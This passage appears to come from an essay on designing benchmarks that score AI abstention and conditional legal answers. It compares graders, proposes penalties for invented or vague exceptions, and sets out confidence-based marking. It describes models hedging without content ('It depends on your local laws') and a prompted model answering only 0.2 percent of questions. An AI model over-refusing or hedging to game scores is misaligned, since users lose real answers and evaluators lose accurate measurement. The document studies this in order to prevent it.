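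Automated graders also differ over what counts as declining to answer. Moon compared two graders, a language model that judged each reply's meaning and a program that searched each reply's first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". On one model's replies, the language model counted 20 percent as abstentions and the program counted 1 percent. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language model's grades matched blind human labels 97 percent of the time, and the program's matched 84 percent. Phrase-matching can therefore misgrade a model that declines in its own words.

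A software fault can do the same. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that their abstention classifier had been failing silently, and that the backup procedure would have marked every abstention as wrong. A builder can catch such faults by grading a few dozen abstentions, conditional answers and plain errors whose correct scores are known.

This evidence covers the instructions that automated graders received and how they classified replies, so it doesn't show whether a doctor or lawyer would mark down a correct answer for stating its conditions. A direct test would randomly give each expert one of two correct answers, such as "No, you can't secretly record your doctor in Los Angeles" or the same sentence followed by California's exception for gathering evidence of extortion. Lower marks for the longer answer would indicate a bias against conditions. A third version, with an irrelevant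 sentence of the same length in place of the exception, would show whether the experts only dislike long answers.

### Hedging without content

Rewarding every hedge would create the opposite problem. "It depends on your local laws" is true of almost any legal question, and a model can produce it without any legal knowledge. A short instruction is enough to produce this kind of caution. Moon's extra line made small models abstain on about nine questions in ten. When Zong and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to output "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2 percent of the questions.

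Scoring rules can deny credit to vague hedges by requiring, for each condition, a verdict that graders can check. "It depends on the state" would earn no credit because it doesn't include what is allowed in any state. Scoring each jurisdiction separately enforces this requirement automatically, since a response earns points only for the jurisdictions where it gives an answer.

The scoring rule should also penalize invented conditions, or a model could list every state as a possible exception. In the 50-jurisdiction example, wrongly adding one state to the exceptions turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, which lowers the score by 5/50 = 0.10. Leaving out a real exception lowers the score by the same amount.

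A benchmark also needs questions that have no exceptions, so that unnecessary hedges lower the score. Zong and colleagues' formula is easy to adapt:

J = share of questions with exceptions where the model states a correct one + share of questions without exceptions where it states none − 1

A model that never states a condition scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. One that always adds a vague caveat scores at most 0, because the caveat is not a correct exception and also counts against it on the plain questions. A model that finds a correct exception 80 percent of the time and adds a needless one 10 percent of the time scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. One correct exception is enough here, so a builder would still need the score for each jurisdiction to check whether the list is complete.

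The second stage of their test is also useful. After a model replies "it depends", the grader can ask for the answer in Los Angeles and in New York. Correct answers to both show that the model could have stated the law in its first reply, and wrong answers show that the hedge hid a lack of knowledge. The first reply should keep its original score, since a real user might not have asked again.

That leaves honest doubt about a particular place, as in "you probably need everyone's consent in Nevada". Kalai and colleagues (2026) note that scoring answers only as correct, wrong or abstained doesn't handle wording such as "I would guess". One of the exam schemes in *Check The Scoreboard*, confidence-based marking, offers a way to do it:

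| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being correct is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| Medium | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

When applied to each jurisdiction separately, this scoring rule gives some credit for a tentative answer and more for a confident, correct one. A model that marks every answer as uncertain can earn at most a third of the points. A confident answer earns 3 points if correct and loses 6 if wrong. If a legal rule holds in 40 of 50 jurisdictions, a model that confidently answers "yes" for all of them averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points out of 3. A builder who wants to discourage that answer therefore still needs a larger penalty or a separate score for the exceptions.
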